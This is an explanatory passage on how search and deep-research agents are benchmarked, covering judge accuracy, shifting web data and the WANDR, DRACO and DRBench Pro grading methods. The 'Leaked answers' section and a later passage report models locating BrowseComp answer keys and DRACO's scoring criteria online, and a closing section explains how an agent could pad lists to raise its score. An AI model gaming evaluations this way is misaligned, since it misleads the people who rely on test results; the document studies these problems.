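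Model judges catch most such cases. Wong and colleagues compared their grading program with human experts on 200 responses to WideSearch tasks. With four different models as the judge, the program agreed with the experts on 97.8% to 98.3% of items. If a judge is right about each item 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it grades a 20-item list without a mistake is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67

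So about a third of such lists would contain at least one misjudged item. Rejecting one correct item out of 20 lowers a list's F1 only from 1 to 0.95, but the list then gets no credit under the fully correct rate.

The judge's errors can't really be independent. WideSearch's English tables average 939 cells, so if the judge had an independent 98% chance of grading each cell correctly, a perfect table of that size would almost never get full marks. But Web2BigTable got full marks on 38.5% of its tables. The judge's errors must be concentrated in a few tables, or in cells where the agent's answer differs from the key. A perfect list is therefore more likely to be graded correctly than the formula suggests, and an imperfect one less likely.

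The 98% may also somewhat overstate how well human and automated scores would agree on new tasks. While building the benchmark, Wong and colleagues compared the two scores for a response to each task and revised any task where agreement was below 95%. They then measured the final agreement on the same tasks. The experts were also judging items against the key, so their agreement shows that the program applied the key faithfully, but not that the key was correct.

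Other studies suggest that accuracy depends on what the judge has to decide. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 200 of their judge's decisions, mostly about short answers, and disagreed with one. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, a model had the harder job of labelling search results, for example by whether they contradicted the correct answer. A person agreed with 164 of 174 labels, or 94%. The sample deliberately included equal numbers of positive and negative labels, so 94% isn't the model's overall accuracy.

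Gupta and colleagues give no such figure when they describe DeepSearchQA's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. NVIDIA's *DeepSearchQA Evaluation for AI-Q Deep Researcher* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o by default instead, so two testers could give the same list different scores.

Fixed rules avoid this variation but have other faults. Jeong found that a simple comparison would mark "12,742 km" wrong if the key had "12742". His program ignores the comma and the unit. It also lets a year match a full date in the same year, so an agent can get credit for a date it only partly found.

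Names are harder to handle by rule. The reviewer in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* treated "Punjabi" and "Western Punjabi" as different answers. Jeong's program can match names when one contains the other, so it might treat them as the same. The right choice depends on how precise an answer the question was meant to require.

### When the pages change

Most list benchmarks put a date in each question, which fixes the year of the data but not the version. The World Bank gets its measles immunisation rates from the World Health Organization and UNICEF, which annually revise their estimates for past years. If a revision raised a small country's 2023 rate from 84% to 85%, the answer key to DeepSearchQA's vaccination question could be missing that country.

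A question tied to a date can also get harder over time. One of Jeong's questions is how many aircraft each Korean low-cost airline operated as of June 2026. The key will stay correct, but an agent that attempts the question in 2028 may find only the 2028 fleet on an airline's website. A lower score could then reflect the question's age rather than a weaker agent.

*LiveSearch* (2026) stores financial questions as code, so that the benchmark can produce a new answer key for each test date. Between 14 and 16 September 2026, the correct answers to 56 of 85 questions changed. An agent that answered every question correctly on 16 September would have scored only 34% against the key from 14 September.

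Even with fresh keys, a model's total score can stay the same while many of its individual results change. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 57 of the 85 questions right on both dates, but it went from right to wrong on 11 questions and from wrong to right on 11 others. New answers don't explain all of the changes in the three models tested, because some results also changed on questions whose answers had stayed the same. Each model ran only once per date, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from chance and how much from the new answers.

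A fixed collection of pages prevents these changes, but it doesn't work for every question. Chen and colleagues removed 42 BrowseComp questions that depended on Google Maps distances, because saved copies of a few map pages wouldn't let an agent measure the distance between whichever two places it chose. A fixed collection also preserves any errors in its pages, but it lets an auditor check a key against the pages used to write it, which may be impossible on the live web.

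### Leaked answers

Agents can also find the answer key. In March 2026, Anthropic reported cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised BrowseComp and obtained its answers. In the multi-agent version, Anthropic identified 11 questions with what it calls unintended solutions, blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight of the answers were still correct, and the overall score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

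Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, found bigger effects for some openly available models. They counted the BrowseComp runs that tried to reach benchmark material, then blocked access to it:

| Model | Runs that tried to reach benchmark material | Accuracy before blocking | Accuracy after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
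| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 63.4% | 58.3% |

The order of the five models stayed the same, but Agents-A1 went from almost level with Apodex-mini to nearly six points behind. On the affected questions, its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 46.5%. It could still answer nearly half of them without the leaked material, so simply counting leaks would overstate how much they raised its score.

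Blocking websites doesn't change what a model learned in training. With no web access, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp's questions, compared with an average of 1.5% for smaller open models. Pang and colleagues attribute this to its broad knowledge. They also point out that a strong model may guess a likely answer and use search only to confirm it. That is a sensible way to answer a question, but it makes BrowseComp a weaker test of searching.

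*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tries to remove this advantage with 335 new questions, designed so that models can't rely on what they already know. To check that these weren't simply harder than BrowseComp's questions, the researchers had people attempt both sets and search for at least two hours before giving up on a question. They solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's.

Agents do much worse on LiveBrowseComp. Pang and colleagues ran the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on both benchmarks with the same harness and with leaks blocked. It scored 66.0% on BrowseComp and 41.1% on LiveBrowseComp. Prior knowledge probably explains much of that gap, although questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for agents.

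For list questions, an agent that copies a leaked key also copies its omissions. In the example with 12 true answers, an agent that copied the 10 in the key would get an F1 of 1 and beat an agent that found all 12 by searching.

Jeong publishes the software for Ko-WideSearch but provides the questions and answers only on request, to reduce the risk of leaks. The drawback is that fewer outsiders will check them for mistakes. Zhao and colleagues could find errors in BrowseComp-Plus because they had its questions, its answers and the documents behind them.

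## Grading coverage without a fixed answer list

Some developers don't write an answer key, because it could be incomplete. A grader can still measure precision by reading the pages an agent cites and judging whether they support its claims. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a total to divide by. Benchmarks from 2026 take this total from a number stated in the task, a checklist written by experts, or a set of facts from Wikipedia.

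*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) describes a way to grade a report using only its citations. A model judge splits the report into separate statements, pairs each with the page cited for it, and merges statements that repeat one fact from one page. The grader then downloads each page, and the judge decides whether the text supports the statement. This gives the share of citations that support their statements and the average number of supported citations per report. Neither measures completeness, since a report with 60 supported statements about the three best-known vaccine trials would have a higher count than one with 40 statements covering all ten trials.

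### A target number of supported records

Tasks in WANDR, a benchmark Perplexity released in July 2026, specify how many items the agent must find. According to a news report reposted by gmagazine, one task requires at least 70 US companies that first announced a new chief executive or finance chief in March or April 2026. For each company, the agent must supply one page about the appointment and another about the company's listing, which makes 140 records for 70 companies.

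Each record contains an item, a page address, excerpts from the page and an answer. The grader reopens the page and checks that it is usable and relevant to the task. It then checks that the excerpts appear there and support every requirement. Perplexity's *WANDR*, the guide to the benchmark's software, adds that the grader matches different names for the same thing and removes duplicates. An OpenAI model does the judging, and Perplexity's service fetches the pages.

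Perplexity based the benchmark's 500 tasks on patterns in its users' requests. Together the tasks require 170,495 records, an average of 341 per task. Many tasks have several levels, such as a number of companies, a number of employees at each company, and a number of pages about each employee.

Precision is the average quality of what the agent submitted. For recall, if the agent submits fewer records than requested, the grader counts each missing record as zero. Each score has a soft version, which gives partial credit for an incomplete company, and a hard version, which counts a company only if everything under it is correct.

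Suppose a task asks for 10 companies with four executives each, and an agent submits eight companies with four executives each. Four companies are entirely correct, and the other four have 10 correct executives out of 16. The agent therefore earns soft credit for 4 + 10/4 = 6.5 companies. If every company counts equally, its scores are

Soft F1 = 2 × 6.5 / (8 + 10) = 0.72

Hard F1 = 2 × 4 / (8 + 10) = 0.44

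This is the usual formula for F1, with the requested number in place of the size of the answer key.

Perplexity tested six commercial systems on WANDR. Its own scored highest, with a soft F1 of 0.363 and a hard F1 of 0.133. Anthropic's came next with 0.249 and 0.072, and none of the others exceeded 0.121 and 0.035. WANDR rejects a true record if the evidence for it is incomplete, which helps explain why these scores are far below the item F1 of over 80% that agents reach on WideSearch.

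For Perplexity's system, 41.4% of the pages lacked something the task required, and 57.5% of the excerpts didn't support the full claim. Neither figure measures how many claims were false, since an excerpt that names a new finance chief but omits the announcement date would fail even if the appointment was real. If both percentages cover the same records, in at least 16% of them the agent found a page with everything the task required but quoted too little of it.

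gmagazine concludes that finding a usable page is usually easy and that turning it into complete evidence is the hard part. However, under a looser check of retrieval alone, Perplexity's soft F1 was still only 0.531. About three quarters of its shortfall from a perfect score was therefore there before the full check of the evidence. Much of this probably came from records the agent never submitted, since gmagazine also reports that agents' lists were short mainly because they delivered too little, not because the grader merged duplicates.

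An agent that submits 50 companies when the task asks for 70 can't have mistaken its list for a complete one. It may have reached a limit, failed to find more or given up. Perplexity's system did better with more effort, reaching a soft F1 of 0.447 at a higher setting, so at the lower setting it had probably missed records or evidence it could have found. But because the task states the number, WANDR tests whether an agent keeps searching, not whether it can judge when an open-ended search is complete.

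### Perplexity's lead on its own benchmark

Nobody outside Perplexity appears to have published a full run of WANDR, and cost may be one reason. Running Perplexity's system on all 500 tasks would cost about $2,600, at $5.20 per task. The most expensive setting in Perplexity's tests cost $324.83 per task, or about $162,000 for all 500. Perplexity warns that page fetching and judging cost extra.

Perplexity may have some advantage on tasks that resemble its own users' requests. It could also benefit because the grader uses Perplexity's page fetcher. If Perplexity's agent reads pages through the same service, it will seldom cite one that the grader can't open. That would explain only a small part of the lead if usable pages are as easy to find as gmagazine reports. The software is public, so an outside group could test this by grading the same submissions with a different fetcher.

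### An expert's checklist

*DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Perplexity benchmark that grades whole reports. The benchmark has 100 tasks in 10 fields, adapted from requests to Perplexity's research agent. One task is to compare the growth of industrial mega-farms, and local resistance to them, in cases including Ukrainian grain, Brazilian soy and Chinese pork. Nobody could list every correct statement such a report might contain.

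An expert drafts a list of criteria with help from a language model, and a second expert proposes revisions. The team then tests the list on Perplexity's own agent. If the agent scores above 90%, the first expert has to revise the task or its criteria, which happened with about 45% of tasks. The finished lists average 39.3 criteria.

A model judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and each has a weight. The score is

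(total weight of the criteria met) / (total of all positive weights)

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 100%. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, as low as −500 for dangerous medical advice. Suppose a list has three desirable criteria worth 10, 10 and 5 points and one fault worth −25. A report that meets the first two criteria scores 20/25, or 80%. If it also commits the fault, its total is negative and it scores zero.

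About 22% of the criteria cover the breadth and depth of the analysis, including its completeness. The largest group, factual accuracy, also measures completeness, because nearly all of its criteria (20.1 of 20.5 per task) describe facts a report should get right, and a report loses the same credit for omitting a fact as for getting it wrong. Perplexity's best system scored 67.9% on factual accuracy, and the credit it lost may reflect omissions as well as false claims. A false statement loses no credit if no criterion covers it.

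As with WANDR, Perplexity's own agent scored highest, at 70.5%. Taking the original requests from cases where users had disliked Perplexity's answer made the test harder for that agent, as did sending back tasks on which it did well.

### How much the judge matters

Zhong and colleagues had three different models grade the same reports. These are some of the scores:

| System | Graded by Gemini 3 Pro | Graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Graded by GPT-5.2 |
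|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 75.5% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8% | 70.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 61.4% | 37.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1% | 49.4% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7% | 58.7% | 31.9% |

Only the top four systems kept their order across judges, although Zhong and colleagues describe the order as stable. OpenAI's agent was five points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 when Gemini graded them and nine points behind when Sonnet did. Sonnet may favour reports written by other Claude models. But GPT-5.2 did not clearly favour OpenAI's agents, and seven systems are too few to show whether judges prefer models from their own developer.

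When the main judge, Gemini 3 Pro, graded the same reports five times, each system's average score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that its scores are accurate, since another consistent judge could score the same reports 20 points lower. The standard deviation also excludes variation from running the agent again or choosing other tasks. If an agent's scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 100 tasks would have a margin of error of about five points.

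Later results are hard to compare with the original ones. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a leaderboard last updated in June, ranks Claude Mythos 5 first with 86.4%. Anthropic ran that test with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge because Gemini 3 Pro is no longer available. The leaderboard also lists two scores for Claude Opus 4.8, 80.4% from Anthropic's test and 58.8% from OpenRouter's. OpenRouter (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge and didn't let the agents run code, so the judge may not account for the whole gap. The rise from 70.5% to 86.4% is therefore poor evidence of how much agents improved in those months.

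### A tree of facts from Wikipedia

*DRBench Pro*, released by researchers at Zhejiang University and Tencent in October 2026, describes an automated way to build a checklist. The method starts with 48 Wikipedia articles, two in each of 24 fields, and follows links up to three steps away. Claude Opus 4.8 chooses which links to keep, with 50 linked pages kept at the first step and up to five from each page after that.

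The result is a tree with the original subject at its root. Each test case keeps 10 of the 50 main branches and everything below them, which gives at most 310 links (10 + 50 + 250). Each link becomes one check, such as whether the report explains how a person is connected to a company. The 144 cases have 44,102 checks, or about 306 per case. Claude then writes a research question about the general theme of the chosen branches, and the agent receives only that question.

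A model judge decides whether the report covers each relationship, and the benchmark turns those decisions into two scores. Breadth gives each of the 10 branches equal weight. Depth gives more weight to the branches that the report covers best, and reduces the credit for a distant fact when the report omits the link leading to it. Overall coverage combines them:

overall coverage = √(breadth × depth)

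Suppose 300 facts are grouped into 10 branches, and two reports each cover 30 of them. One covers three facts in every branch, and the other covers all 30 facts in a single branch. A simple count would give both 10%. The second report's breadth would also be 10%, because it covers nothing in nine of the 10 branches, but its depth would be much higher.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall coverage of the 16 agents tested, at 57.04%, with 53.09% for breadth and 61.91% for depth. Grok 4.5 came second at 50.98%. Three experts rated 72 reports to check whether the scores reflect quality. Agreement between the overall coverage scores and the experts' overall ratings was 0.833, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.597 for a simple count of facts. The tree structure therefore seems to capture something experts value.

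The percentage depends heavily on which model built the tree. When the researchers rebuilt 10 cases with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 instead of Claude, Claude Opus 5's average fell from 56.84% to 40.20%. It still came first among the four agents in that comparison, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. So 57.04% is a share of the facts a model chose, not of everything worth knowing about a subject, and an agent may score higher when a related model chose them.

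The source of the facts may matter too. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.53% when it searched the web and 47.94% in a harness that could search only a stored copy of Wikipedia. The harnesses differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source. But an agent searching the web can find relevant material that Wikipedia lacks, and it gets no credit for that material under the checks.

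Coverage also can't replace F1, because it doesn't measure precision. A report that adds false or irrelevant statements keeps the credit for every check it has met. And a report that leaves out most of the 306 facts may be better for a user who wants a two-page briefing.

### Stopping at the grader's target

Each of these methods can give full marks for an incomplete search. Suppose 30 companies recalled a certain kind of battery last year, and a user wants to know about all of them. The numbers below are invented, and each method is reduced to the part that concerns completeness:

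| What the grader counts as complete | Coverage score after meeting that standard | Share of the 30 recalls found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 recalls with supporting pages, the number the task requests | 100% | 67% |
| 12 recalls on an expert's checklist | 100% | 40% |
| 15 recalls linked from Wikipedia | 100% | 50% |

An agent that went on to find all 30 recalls would get no higher coverage score under any of them.

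An agent that knows it needs 20 items can stop once it has found them, since further searching costs money without improving its score. An agent graded against a hidden checklist of twelve items can't deliberately stop at the twelfth. But developers who train agents on such checklists may teach them to look for what experts usually list and then stop.

An agent can also find a hidden checklist online. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that during OpenRouter's test a model searched for and found DRACO's scoring criteria on the web. OpenRouter blocked the sites and repeated the test. An agent that has read the criteria could write a report to satisfy each one without looking for anything else.

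A requested number can also be too high. If a task asked for 20 recalls and only 14 existed, an agent that found them all would have a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.82. By the rule derived earlier, adding a doubtful record would raise its expected F1 if the record had more than a 41% chance of passing the grader. The agent would expect to score higher by padding its list with such records than by reporting that no more recalls exist.

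### Real requests and repeatable scores

Benchmarks built from real requests test the work people give these agents, including large collections that have no official list. DRBench Pro instead draws its questions from linked Wikipedia pages. Its researchers reviewed all 144 questions and rated each as worth researching, but those ratings don't show how often people ask such questions.

DRACO's tasks differ from what users typed, however, because a language model removed personal details and then made the requests more specific and often broader. For example, a request about executive pay at Google might become a comparison of executive pay at Google, Meta and Apple. A separate filter kept only tasks for which several experts should agree on what makes a good answer. This makes grading more objective but excludes requests for help with questions that experts dispute. Outsiders also can't check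 how well the tasks represent the original requests, because those are private.

The three methods leave different amounts to judgment. Whether an excerpt gives the date of an appointment is a narrow question on which two people would usually agree. Whether a report on mega-farms deserves 10 points for discussing a trade-off depends on both the judge and the expert who set the weight. The checks in *DRBench Pro* are also narrow, and the judge usually agreed with people about them, but a language model chose which facts to include, which takes more judgment than the checks do.

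WANDR's scores may be the hardest to repeat exactly, even though its individual checks are narrow. Its grader reads the live web, so a record can fail because a company moved its press release after the agent found it, and the same submission could score lower a year later. Testers could prevent this by saving a copy of each page when the agent submits its records, which would also let others check the judge's decisions.
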